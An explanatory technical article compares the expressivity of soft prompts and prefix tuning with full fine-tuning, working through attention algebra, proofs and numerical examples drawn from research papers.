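# Expressivity limits of soft prompts and prefix tuning compared with full fine-tuning

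## What a soft prompt, a prefix and full fine-tuning each change in a transformer

Soft prompts and prefixes adapt a pretrained language model to a task without changing the model's weights. An engineer trains a small set of vectors and places them in front of the user's input. Full fine-tuning, the older method, continues training the model on examples of the task and updates all of its weights. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) proposed trained vectors at every layer of the model, and *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) described a simpler version with vectors only at the input. The appeal of both methods is largely economic, since a company with a hundred tasks can store one model and a hundred small files instead of a hundred models.

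The capabilities of the small files are less clear. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argued in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that, because of the way attention works, soft prompts and prefixes can draw out skills a model already has but cannot teach it a wholly new one. Judging that argument requires knowing how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, handles its input.

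### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers learned in pretraining. The first layer receives one embedding per position, along with information about that position's place in the sequence. Each position then carries a running vector called the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds its output to. If we ignore normalisation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does for simplicity, the stream at any depth equals the starting embedding plus all the outputs added so far.

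A layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions, and then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms each position separately.

Attention does its work through heads, and each head has three weight matrices. Write $x_i$ for the vector that enters the layer at position $i$. The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets how much of the value at $j$ flows to $i$:

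$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left((W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)/\sqrt{k}\right)}{\sum_{r\le i}\exp\left((W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_r)/\sqrt{k}\right)},\qquad t_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_V x_j .$$

Here $k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $t_i$ is the head's output at position $i$. With several heads, the layer adds their outputs. The exponentials and the division make up the softmax function, which turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

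The sum over $r\le i$ encodes a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. GPT-style models, which generate text one token at a time, use this mask throughout. T5, the Google model that Lester and colleagues used, has an encoder that reads the input without this mask, so every position can attend to every other, and a decoder that generates the output.

The content positions are those that hold the user's input and the model's response, not the prompt or prefix. The relative attention pattern is the set of ratios between the weights that one position gives to the content positions. In the example above, the first position gets about 2.7 times the weight of the second. Halving all three weights would not change the ratios, so the relative pattern would stay the same.

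### What each method trains and what it freezes

Ordinary prompting puts a sequence of tokens, written by a person or found by a search program, before the input. The model looks up the embeddings of those tokens in its own embedding table, and nothing is trained.

A soft prompt is a sequence of $n_S$ free vectors $s_1,\dots,s_{n_S}$, each of length $d$, placed before the embedded input. These vectors don't have to be the embeddings of real tokens. Training runs the whole model, measures the error on the desired response, passes the gradient back through the frozen layers and changes only the $s_i$. This procedure is usually called prompt tuning.

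At every layer $l$, a prefix adds $n_S$ trained vectors $s_1^l,\dots,s_{n_S}^l$ in front of the content positions, which can attend to them. These vectors are not computed from the layer below. Petrov and colleagues treat each $s_i^l$ as an input to the attention layer, so it produces both a key, $W_K s_i^l$, and a value, $W_V s_i^l$. Li and Liang's original version trains the keys and values directly. That version is at least as flexible, because it can use the key and value produced by any vector $s$, as well as pairs that may not come from any single $s$.

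Full fine-tuning updates all the pretrained weights, including $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V in every attention head and the weights of every MLP. Some papers, including Lester and colleagues', call it "model tuning".

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) sits between the two approaches. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $\Delta W$ to add to it. For a $d\times d$ weight matrix, the correction is the product of a $d\times r$ matrix and an $r\times d$ matrix, with $r$ small, so its rank is at most $r$. At $d=4{,}096$ and $r=1$, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers for a matrix that has nearly 16.8 million.

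| Method | Trained | Frozen | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | nothing (tokens chosen by hand or search) | all weights | none |
| Soft prompt | $n_S$ vectors before the input embeddings | all weights | $n_S d$ |
| Prefix | $n_S$ vectors, or keys and values, before the content in each of $L$ layers | all weights | $L n_S d$, or about twice that with separate keys and values |
| LoRA | low-rank corrections to chosen weight matrices | the pretrained weights themselves | $2dr$ for each $d\times d$ matrix |
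| Full fine-tuning | every weight | nothing | all |

Soft prompts and prefixes train far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. For T5-XXL, the largest T5 model, Lester and colleagues count 20,480 parameters in a soft prompt of 5 tokens (5 vectors of 4,096 numbers each) and 11 billion in a fully fine-tuned copy, about 540,000 times as many. Their default prompt of 100 tokens had about 410,000 parameters. Li and Liang's prefix for one table-to-text task had about 250,000 parameters, on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million.

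The methods differ in more than parameter count. LoRA and full fine-tuning both change the model's existing weights, whereas a prefix leaves them fixed and extends the network. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction in its classification of tuning methods. Full fine-tuning can reach anything LoRA can, because LoRA's corrected weights are among those full fine-tuning could produce. This argument does not cover prefixes, which add something to the computation that the original network did not have. Petrov and colleagues' claim that prefix tuning is "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning therefore requires a proof about attention, since a parameter count cannot establish it.

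### Why every text prompt is a soft prompt, and every soft prompt a prefix

Text prompts are a special case of soft prompts, because using the embeddings of a text prompt's tokens as the soft prompt makes the model compute exactly the same thing. Not every soft prompt corresponds to a text prompt, since a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows only $V^{n_S}$ prompts of length $n_S$, while the free vectors range over a continuum. Petrov and colleagues checked that this difference affects the output of a real model, LLaMA-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Prompting it with each single token in turn produced 24,426 different completions. By varying one free vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and they did not claim to have found them all.

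A prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt. To construct it, we run the frozen model on the soft prompt and record the vectors entering each layer at the prompt positions. With these vectors as the prefix, later positions attend to the same keys and values as before, so the output is unchanged. The reverse is not true in general, because a prefix can hold vectors at layer 10, say, that no soft prompt would produce there. A soft prompt has $n_S d$ free parameters, and the frozen layers determine the vectors at its positions in every later layer.

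The recording trick relies on the causal mask, which lets prompt positions attend only to one another because they come first. Their vectors at every layer are therefore the same for any input. Without the mask, prompt positions also attend to the input, so their deeper vectors vary with it and no fixed prefix can reproduce them. Lester and colleagues saw this as an advantage of soft prompts in T5, because the deeper layers can adjust a soft prompt's representation to the input, whereas prefix activations are the same for every example. A limit proved for prefixes therefore also applies to soft prompts in GPT-style models, but not necessarily to those in the T5 encoder. Much of the best-known evidence for soft prompts comes from T5.

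### Three things that "cannot" may mean

A soft prompt or a prefix can fail at a task for at least three reasons, and papers often use the same verb for all of them.

A prefix lacks the expressivity for a task if no setting of its vectors makes the frozen model compute the required function. Only a proof or an exhaustive search can establish this. A transformer with fixed weights is a universal approximator for a class of functions if changing only the prompt can bring it as close as desired to any function in that class.

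Gradient descent may fail to find a good setting even when one exists, and experiments show this happening with prefixes. Li and Liang found that updating the prefix directly was unstable and slightly worse, so during training they generated it from a smaller matrix through an MLP, then discarded the MLP and kept only the resulting vectors. *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024) compared the two procedures on held-out tasks, and training through the MLP beat direct training under every initialisation tried. Both procedures produce an ordinary prefix, and direct training could in principle have reached the same one, so the gap comes from optimisation rather than expressivity. Optimisation is also a problem for soft prompts, which converge much more slowly than full fine-tuning according to *Delta Tuning* (2022).

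Efficiency concerns how many vectors a setting needs and how large they must be. A setting may exist but need an impractical number of vectors, or vectors of extreme size. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) bounds the number of prompt tokens sufficient for purpose-built transformers. In its general result, this number grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With a different activation function in the first layer, a fixed number of tokens is enough, however small the error. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) finds that the magnitude of the prompt vectors trades off against prompt length and the model's hidden dimension.

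One successful training run shows that suitable parameter values exist, at least for the inputs tested, but even many failed runs do not show that there are none. A proof that such values exist also does not guarantee that training will find them. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) attaches this caveat to the approximation results for prefixes.

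Confusing the meanings leads to wrong conclusions, as two opposite results show. Li and Liang compared a full prefix with trained vectors at the input layer only, on a task of turning tables of restaurant data into sentences. The full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, and the input-layer vectors scored at most 62.2. They concluded that tuning the embedding layer alone is not expressive enough. They may be right, but the scores would look the same if the input-layer vectors were merely harder to train. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) found that prefixes did worse overall than soft prompts despite having more parameters. Limited expressivity cannot explain this in a causal model, because the better soft prompt is equivalent to a prefix of the same length. Either training failed to find that prefix, or it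 found one that fitted the training data but generalised badly. Overfitting is possible, since Li and Liang saw prefixes beyond a certain length reach lower training loss but slightly worse test scores.

### The disputed claim

What people usually mean by the limits of soft prompts is three separate claims, resting on different kinds of evidence.

A prefix does not change the relative attention pattern over the content in the layer where it sits. It can only shift that layer's output by a bias that lies in the span of the prefix's own value vectors. Petrov and colleagues derived this result mathematically and interpret it as a restriction on what the whole model can learn.

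The second claim, from Lester and colleagues, is by contrast that the gap in benchmark scores between soft prompts and full fine-tuning closes as models grow, until the two match at 11 billion parameters. Five years later, reviewers still disagree about how far to trust this. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates soft prompts as reliable and cites Lester and colleagues for the claim that they perform comparably to full fine-tuning. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes prompt tuning as often unstable and typically worse than LoRA.

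Third, trained input vectors elicit skills that a model's frozen weights already implement, but do not teach it new ones. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) gives an informal version of this claim, in which a new task must be "not too different" from those in pretraining, so that the weights contain the circuits it needs. Petrov and colleagues' support for the claim comes mostly from toy problems, and they left open whether the limits apply to large pretrained models.

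The third claim does not follow from the first without further argument, because the first concerns only a fixed relative attention pattern within one layer, and a model has dozens of layers with MLPs in between. The third claim can also become circular. If the only evidence that a skill was "already in the weights" is that some prefix elicited it, then "prefixes only elicit" is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. Testing the claim requires independent knowledge of what the frozen model can do, for instance from training it from scratch on a known list of tasks.

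The second claim does not refute the third either. During pretraining, a large model may have learned most of the skills that a standard language benchmark tests. Eliciting those skills would then be enough for a high score, and parity with full fine-tuning would be unsurprising. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) suggests that tuned prompts, though less expressive, may even beat tuned weights where a model generalises better from its context than from changes to its weights. Benchmark parity would be evidence against "elicits but cannot teach" only on tasks that the frozen model demonstrably lacked the skills to do.

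## Proof that a prefix leaves relative attention unchanged within one layer

Petrov and colleagues use a few lines of algebra on the softmax formula to prove that a prefix cannot change relative attention. They start with one attention head and a prefix of one vector, then extend the proof to longer prefixes. The proof holds for every choice of prefix vectors, so better training cannot overcome this limit on expressivity.

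### The derivation for one prefix vector

For a given attention head and content position $i$, let $z_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)/\sqrt{k}$ be the score between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, and let $Z_i=\sum_{r\le i}\exp(z_{ir})$ be the softmax denominator. Without a prefix, the attention weights are $A_{ij}=\exp(z_{ij})/Z_i$.

Now place a trained vector $s$ in front of the content, at position 0, with score $z_{i0}=(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Ks)/\sqrt{k}$. The content scores stay as they were, because each depends only on two content vectors and the frozen matrices. The sum in the denominator gains one term:

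$$A'_{i0}=\frac{\exp(z_{i0})}{\exp(z_{i0})+Z_i},\qquad A'_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(z_{i0})+Z_i}\quad\text{for content positions } j .$$

Write $\lambda_i$ for $A'_{i0}$, the attention that position $i$ gives to the prefix. Multiplying and dividing the content weight by $Z_i$ gives

$$A'_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{Z_i}\cdot\frac{Z_i}{\exp(z_{i0})+Z_i}=(1-\lambda_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

The factor $1-\lambda_i$ is the same for every content position $j$, so it cancels when we divide one content weight by another, which proves that relative attention stays fixed. In Petrov and colleagues' illustration, if "tomato" attends most to "salad" in some context, no prefix can make it attend more to another word in that context. The prefix itself may still receive more attention than "salad".

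The head's output is the weighted sum of values, so the new weights go straight into it:

$$t'_i=\lambda_iW_Vs+\sum_{j\le i}(1-\lambda_i)A_{ij}W_Vx_j=\lambda_iW_Vs+(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i .$$

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so $\lambda_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The new output is therefore a weighted average of the old output $t_i$ and the prefix's value vector $W_Vs$. The added term $\lambda_iW_Vs$ is usually called a bias, but the prefix also multiplies the old output by $1-\lambda_i$, so the old output contributes almost nothing when the prefix takes nearly all the attention.

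### A worked example

Suppose three content positions have scores $\ln 6$, $\ln 3$ and $\ln 1$ for a query. Their exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, so the softmax denominator is 10. Adding a prefix vector with score $\ln 10$ raises the denominator to 20.

| Position | Score | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | $\ln 10$ | none | 0.5 | $(-2,4)$ |
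| Content 1 | $\ln 6$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | $(2,0)$ |
| Content 2 | $\ln 3$ | 0.3 | 0.15 | $(0,2)$ |
| Content 3 | $\ln 1$ | 0.1 | 0.05 | $(4,4)$ |

The prefix halves every content weight, so the first is still six times the third. Without the prefix, the output is $0.6(2,0)+0.3(0,2)+0.1(4,4)=(1.6,\,1.0)$. With the prefix, it is $0.3(2,0)+0.15(0,2)+0.05(4,4)+0.5(-2,4)=(-0.2,\,2.5)$. This is the midpoint of $(1.6,1.0)$ and $(-2,4)$, which agrees with the formula.

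The content does affect the size of the bias, through $Z_i$. If all three content scores dropped by $\ln 10$, their exponentials would sum to 1 and the weights without a prefix would still be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The same prefix would then take $10/11$ of the attention, or about 91%. A prefix can therefore have a larger effect where nothing in the content matches the query well.

### What full fine-tuning can do to the same head

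Full fine-tuning changes the scores themselves. Combine the query and key matrices into $H=W_Q^\top W_K$, so that $z_{ij}=x_i^\top Hx_j/\sqrt{k}$. Fine-tuning replaces $H$ with $H+\Delta H$ and $W_V$ with $W_V+\Delta W_V$. If the vectors entering the layer are the same as before, the output becomes

$$t^{\mathrm{ft}}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\frac{\exp\left(x_i^\top(H+\Delta H)x_j/\sqrt{k}\right)}{\sum_{r\le i}\exp\left(x_i^\top(H+\Delta H)x_r/\sqrt{k}\right)}\,(W_V+\Delta W_V)\,x_j .$$

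The trained part $\Delta H$ multiplies the content vector $x_j$ in the numerators, so it changes the ratio between the weights on positions $j$ and $r$ by a factor of $\exp\left(x_i^\top\Delta H(x_j-x_r)/\sqrt{k}\right)$. For a prefix, this factor is always 1. The number of trained parameters does little to explain the difference, since even a rank-one LoRA correction to $W_K$ can change the ratio.

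Petrov and colleagues write that fine-tuning can change attention patterns "arbitrarily", which is a little too strong for a single head. Two content positions with identical input vectors always get identical attention weights, whatever $\Delta H$ is.

Suppose fine-tuning reverses the weights in the example to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and leaves the values unchanged. The output becomes $(2.6,\,3.0)$. A prefix can match it exactly on this one input. If the prefix's score stays at $\ln 10$ and its value is $(3.6,\,5.0)$, the output is the midpoint of that value and the old output $(1.6,\,1.0)$, which is $(2.6,\,3.0)$.

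Take another input with the same query and keys, but with the values of the first and third tokens swapped. Such an input can exist if $W_V$ preserves token features that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ discard. The fine-tuned head outputs $(1.6,1.0)$. The frozen head outputs $(2.6,3.0)$ without a prefix, so the prefixed head outputs $(3.1,4.0)$, which is far from the fine-tuned output.

No other prefix vector matches the fine-tuned output on both inputs. The query and keys are the same for both, so $\lambda_i$ and the prefix's contribution are too. Going from the original input to the swapped one therefore changes the prefixed output by $(1-\lambda_i)$ times $(1.0,\,2.0)$, which raises both coordinates, while the fine-tuned output falls by $(1.0,\,2.0)$. A prefix can set a head's output to almost any value for one input, but it has little control over how that output varies with the content.

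### Longer prefixes

With $n_S$ prefix vectors the denominator gains $n_S$ terms instead of one, and the content numerators still don't change. If $\lambda_{im}$ is the attention from position $i$ to prefix vector $s_m$, and $\lambda_i$ is now the total over all of them, the output is

$$t'_i=\sum_{m=1}^{n_S}\lambda_{im}W_Vs_m+(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i .$$

The bias is a linear combination of the vectors $W_Vs_1,\dots,W_Vs_{n_S}$, so it lies in a subspace whose dimension is at most $n_S$, and smaller if those vectors are linearly dependent. The dimension also can't exceed the width of the head, which is the length of its value vectors before the layer maps them back to $d$ numbers.

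The direction of the bias within the subspace can vary with the query. Suppose a prefix has two vectors with values $(-2,4)$ and $(4,0)$. Their scores are $\ln 9$ and $\ln 1$ for one query and $\ln 1$ and $\ln 9$ for another, and the exponentials of the content scores sum to 10 in both cases. The prefix receives half the attention each time, but the bias is $(-0.7,\,1.8)$ for the first query and $(1.7,\,0.2)$ for the second.

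The phrase "fixed direction" in Petrov and colleagues' abstract describes a prefix of one vector. In the body of the paper, they state the subspace result for longer prefixes. They also report that trained prefixes hardly varied the direction of the bias within the subspace, because the split of attention among the prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs. They guess that this happens because each $s_m$ has to both attract attention through $W_K$ and set the direction of the bias through $W_V$, and the best vector for one may be poor for the other.

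A layer with several heads loosens the phrase further. Each head $h$ has its own matrices, so it gives the prefix its own share of attention $\lambda_i^h$ and has its own value vector $W_V^hs$. For a prefix of one vector, the layer's output is

$$t'_i=\sum_h\lambda_i^hW_V^hs+\sum_h(1-\lambda_i^h)\,t_i^h .$$

The bias is now a mixture of several vectors whose proportions vary with the input, so even a one-vector prefix need not shift the layer's output in a constant direction. The original head outputs also shrink by different factors, so their sum is not a scaled copy of the original layer output.

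The theorem applies to each head separately, so a prefix can still change how much each head contributes relative to the others. Suppose one head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between tokens A and B, and another splits it 0.2 to 0.8. Added together, the heads give A and B equal weight. If the prefix takes 90% of the attention in the first head and 10% in the second, the totals become 0.26 for A and 0.74 for B. The ratio within each head is unchanged, but the layer now draws mostly on B. However, the frozen model must already contain heads with the attention patterns the task needs.

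### The prefix as a parallel adapter

The weighted-average formula is older than Petrov and colleagues' paper. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived it to compare prefixes with adapters, which are small trainable networks inserted into a frozen model. An adapter multiplies a vector $h$ by a matrix that reduces it to $r$ numbers, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length, and adds the result to $h$.

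In He and colleagues' version of the formula, the prefix term has the same shape. For one head with prefix keys $k_m$ and prefix values $v_m$,

$$t'_i=(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i+\lambda_i\,\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_i=\sum_{m=1}^{n_S}\frac{\exp\left((W_Qx_i)^\top k_m/\sqrt{k}\right)}{\sum_{r=1}^{n_S}\exp\left((W_Qx_i)^\top k_r/\sqrt{k}\right)}\,v_m .$$

Scoring the query against the $n_S$ prefix keys reduces it to $n_S$ numbers. Softmax then acts as the nonlinear function on these numbers, and multiplying the result by the prefix values restores the vector's original length. The number of prefix vectors, $n_S$, corresponds to the adapter's inner width $r$ because both limit the rank of the change.

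The prefix term still differs from an ordinary adapter. It computes its change from the layer's input $x_i$, in parallel with the frozen attention, whereas an adapter works on the output afterwards. It also has the gate $\lambda_i$, which an adapter lacks, and it acts on each head separately. He et al. point out that acting on each head separately makes prefixes more expressive than adapters of the same size. If a model of width $d$ has $N_h$ heads, each head is $d/N_h$ wide, so a prefix with at least $d/N_h$ vectors can give full-rank updates to each head. With $d=4{,}096$ and 32 heads, that takes 128 prefix vectors. An adapter on the whole attention output would need an inner width of 4,096 to give a full-rank update.

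He et al. tested whether acting on each attention head separately makes a practical difference, using English-to-Romanian translation with a multilingual version of BART. With the number of trained parameters limited to 0.1% of the model's total, a prefix of 30 vectors scored 35.2 BLEU and a parallel adapter on the attention layer scored 33.7. An adapter that acted on each head separately reached 35.3, so most of the prefix's advantage seems to come from doing the same. Removing the gate from the prefix lowered its score by only 0.3 points. With 200 prefix vectors, the prefix and the ordinary parallel adapter both scored 35.6.

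Each attention head in that model has dimension 64, so a prefix of 200 vectors can span a head's whole output space, while a prefix of 30 cannot. Going from 30 to 200 vectors raised the score by 0.4 BLEU. At least on this task, the dimension of the subspace does not seem to be the main limit on prefixes.

He and colleagues use this equation to argue that prefixes are more expressive than single-headed adapters, while Petrov and colleagues use it to show that they are less expressive than full fine-tuning.

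Once a prefix is long enough for its values to span the head's output space, the subspace result no longer rules out any direction. The prefix is still constrained, because $\Delta_i$ depends only on the query at position $i$ and the trained vectors. In the model's first layer, $x_i$ holds only the current token and its position. However long the prefix is, $\Delta_i$ in that layer is the same for the word "bank" at position 7 whether the sentence is about rivers or money. The rest of the sentence can affect only the gate $\lambda_i$ and the old output $t_i$.

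Longer prefixes therefore also fail on the two-input example. Both inputs have the same query and keys, so they share the same $\Delta_i$ and $\lambda_i$, and the prefixed output still moves in the wrong direction. This restriction on where information comes from matters more than the direction of the bias for judging what prefixes can learn.

### Separate keys and values

The result also covers Li and Liang's version, which trains keys and values separately. The derivation does not require the prefix's key and value to come from the same vector, because the key affects only the score $z_{i0}$ and the value appears only in the added term. Replacing $W_Ks$ with a free key and $W_Vs$ with a free value leaves the content numerators unchanged, so the ratios stay fixed and the bias lies in the span of the free values.

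Training the keys and values separately would remove the conflict that Petrov and colleagues suspect, because one vector would attract attention and another would set the direction. But it may not produce better prefixes. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that generating the prefix through an MLP during training, as Li and Liang did, gives the keys and values a shared structure, which reduces the number of examples needed to estimate the parameters well. This would improve training without increasing expressivity.

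### When the result holds

The proof compares a layer with and without a prefix, and it requires the query vector and all the content vectors entering the layer to be identical in both cases. This is true in the lowest layer that has a prefix. In their version of the theorem, Li and colleagues state that above that layer, the content ratios match what the same layer would compute on its current inputs without its own prefix. These ratios can differ from those in the pretrained model because prefixes in lower layers have already altered the inputs. For the same reason, the comparison has to use the same text. If a prefix leads the model to generate a different word, the content at later positions is different and the theorem does not apply to the comparison.

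The proof also requires each token's attention weight before normalisation to depend only on the query and that token's own key. Softmax has this property. Sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, does not, because an extra position can move the threshold and change the ratios. Some recent models add a learned constant, known as an attention sink, to the softmax denominator. The proof still holds for these models because the constant scales every content weight by the same factor. LLaMA-Adapter, a relative of prefix tuning, normalises the prefix and the content separately, and Li and colleagues note that its content weights don't change at all.

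Position encodings can change the inputs unnoticed, which breaks the condition that they stay the same. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position number to the token embedding. If a ten-vector prefix shifts the content by ten positions, every $x_i$ entering the first layer changes, and the ratios may change as a result. A fair comparison therefore keeps the content's position numbers the same. Rotary encodings, which most current models use, make the score depend on the distance between two tokens. Shifting all the content by the same amount preserves these distances and therefore the ratios. T5's additive distance terms also preserve the ratios between content tokens, although the attention that the prefix gets depends on the distance the software assigns to it.

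The result carries over from prefixes to soft prompts if we record the soft prompt's keys and values at every layer and use them as a prefix, but positions matter here too. Li and colleagues tested this on a small three-layer decoder with rotary encodings. The soft prompt and the recorded prefix agreed to within about $10^{-15}$ when the content had the same position numbers in both models. They differed by 1.3 when the content in the prefixed model started again from position zero. Rotating the prefix keys back by the length of the prompt restored the agreement.

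Petrov and colleagues note that the result also holds for trained vectors placed after the input in every layer, because these vectors are also fixed. It doesn't necessarily hold beyond the first layer for a soft prompt placed after the input. The soft prompt's positions can attend to the input, so their keys and values in later layers depend on it.

### Whether fine-tuning can also imitate a prefix

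In October 2023, Petrov and colleagues called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and wrote that they "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In their ICLR 2024 abstract, they changed these phrases to "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to learn". The derivation stayed the same, and the later wording fits it better.

"Strictly less expressive" means that fine-tuning can produce everything a prefix can, and also something a prefix can't. For a single head, the two-input example shows that fine-tuning can produce something a prefix can't, but Li and colleagues prove that it can't produce everything a prefix can. They wrote their technical report with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 and did not submit it to a journal or conference, but this argument is short enough to check by hand.

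With a single content token $x$ and no prefix, the head's softmax always returns 1, so its output is $W_Vx$, a linear function of $x$, whatever values fine-tuning gives the three matrices. Adding a prefix $s$ changes the output to $\lambda(x)W_Vs+(1-\lambda(x))W_Vx$, where $\lambda(x)$, the attention weight on the prefix, varies with $x$. In one dimension, with $s$ and every matrix equal to 1, the prefix's score is $x$ and the token's own score is $x^2$. At $x=0$, 1 and 2 the outputs are 0.5, 1 and about 1.88. These points do not lie on a straight line, so retraining the head's own weights without a prefix cannot reproduce them, even with a constant bias added.

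The exceptions are heads that already have something like a prefix built in. Some implementations include a trainable extra key and value, and fine-tuning those could reproduce a one-vector prefix exactly. For an ordinary head, each method can express functions the other can't. Full fine-tuning can also change the MLPs and every other layer, which might make up for what one head can't do, but Li and colleagues leave open whether it always can.

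## How a prefix in one layer alters attention in the layers above

The one-layer proof covers only the lowest layer with a prefix, because the layer above receives vectors that the prefix has already shifted. That layer computes different queries and keys from them, so the proof does not show that its attention ratios stay fixed. Petrov and colleagues analyzed the second layer of a simplified model, and they argue that a prefix remains limited even in a deeper model. Their algebra is correct, but it allows a prefix to do more than their summary suggests.

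### The four terms in the second layer's scores

The model has two attention layers with nothing between them, so layer 1's output is layer 2's input. We take one head per layer. Without a prefix, layer 1 outputs $t_i$ at position $i$, and layer 2 scores the match between query position $i$ and key position $j$ as $z_{ij}=t_i^\top H_2t_j/\sqrt{k}$, where $H_2$ is layer 2's combined query-key matrix.

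A one-vector prefix in layer 1 changes $t_i$ to $\lambda_i\mu+(1-\lambda_i)t_i$. Here $\mu=W_Vs$ is the prefix's value vector and $\lambda_i$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to the prefix. Substituting this for both the query and the key and multiplying out gives

$$z'_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\Big(\underbrace{\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^\top H_2\mu}_{\text{prefix term}}+\underbrace{\lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i^\top H_2\mu}_{\text{query term}}+\underbrace{\lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^\top H_2t_j}_{\text{key term}}+\underbrace{(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^\top H_2t_j}_{\text{old score, shrunk}}\Big).$$

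The prefix term matches $\mu$ with itself. The query term matches the old output at the query position with $\mu$, and the key term matches $\mu$ with the old output at the key position. The last term is the pretrained score, scaled down. Because the key term varies across keys, a prefix in layer 1 can change the relative attention pattern in layer 2.

Petrov and colleagues accept this but call the change linear. In their reading, the query term and the key term each depend on one position, and only the original score depends on the pair. Full fine-tuning can replace $H_2$ with $H_2+\Delta H_2$, which changes how queries and keys match. This change is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the query and in the key separately and involves their product.

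Their labels describe only the products of vectors, such as $t_i^\top H_2\mu$, and leave out the shares in front of them. The query term also contains $\lambda_j$, which belongs to the key position. Whether this matters depends on how much the shares vary.

### When every position gives the prefix the same share

Suppose every position gives the prefix the same share $\lambda$. For a given query, the prefix term and the query term are then the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. With $b_j=\mu^\top H_2t_j/\sqrt{k}$, the ratio between the attention weights on keys $j$ and $r$ becomes

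$$\frac{A'_{ij}}{A'_{ir}}=\exp\Big((1-\lambda)^2(z_{ij}-z_{ir})+\lambda(1-\lambda)(b_j-b_r)\Big).$$

Here the prefix multiplies all the old score differences by $(1-\lambda)^2$, which flattens the attention pattern, and adds a score that depends only on the key. If layer 2 has its own prefix, that prefix scales all the content weights equally, so this ratio doesn't change.

For example, suppose layer 1 outputs $(1,0)$ at query position A and key position 1, and $(0,1)$ at query position B and key position 2. If $H_2/\sqrt{k}$ is twice the identity matrix, query A attends more to key 1 and query B attends more to key 2. Now suppose a prefix with value $\mu=(0,4)$ receives half the attention at every position.

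| Query and key | Old score | Prefix term | Query term | Key term | Old score, shrunk | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| A, 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| B, 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

Key 1's share of the attention that query A gives to the two keys falls from 88% to 18%. A prefix cannot cause this kind of reversal within its own layer. Key 2 already had the larger share of query B's attention to the two keys, and that share rises slightly because the key term raises key 2's score for every query.

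The prefix still can't make the two queries swap their preferred keys. A swap would reverse the sign of the contrast between them, which is A's score for key 1 minus its score for key 2, less the same difference for B. This contrast is $(2-0)-(0-2)=4$ with the old scores and $(8.5-10)-(10-12.5)=1$ with the new ones, which is the old value times $(1-\lambda)^2$. Terms that depend only on the query or only on the key cancel in this contrast, so with equal shares a prefix can shrink it but can't reverse it or make it nonzero where it was zero. Full fine-tuning can do either, for instance by flipping the sign of $H_2$.

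### When the shares differ

Assuming that every content position gives the prefix the same share of its attention is convenient but unrealistic. In a GPT-style model, the first content position can attend only to itself and the prefix, while later positions can also attend to the content before them. If all attention scores are equal, the first position gives a one-vector prefix half its attention and the tenth gives it one eleventh. Petrov and colleagues measured attention to a ten-vector prefix in GPT-2, but they rescaled the ten weights to sum to one, so their plot doesn't show how the prefix's total share varies.

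The two queries can swap keys if positions give the prefix unequal shares of their attention. Suppose the four outputs and $H_2$ are the same as before, but the prefix has the value $(-3,4)$, and key position 1 gives it half its attention while the other three positions give it almost none. The output at key position 1 then moves from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,2)$, and the others hardly move. Query A now scores key 1 at about $-2$ and key 2 at about 0, while query B scores them at about 4 and 2. Each query now scores the other key higher, by the same margin as before.

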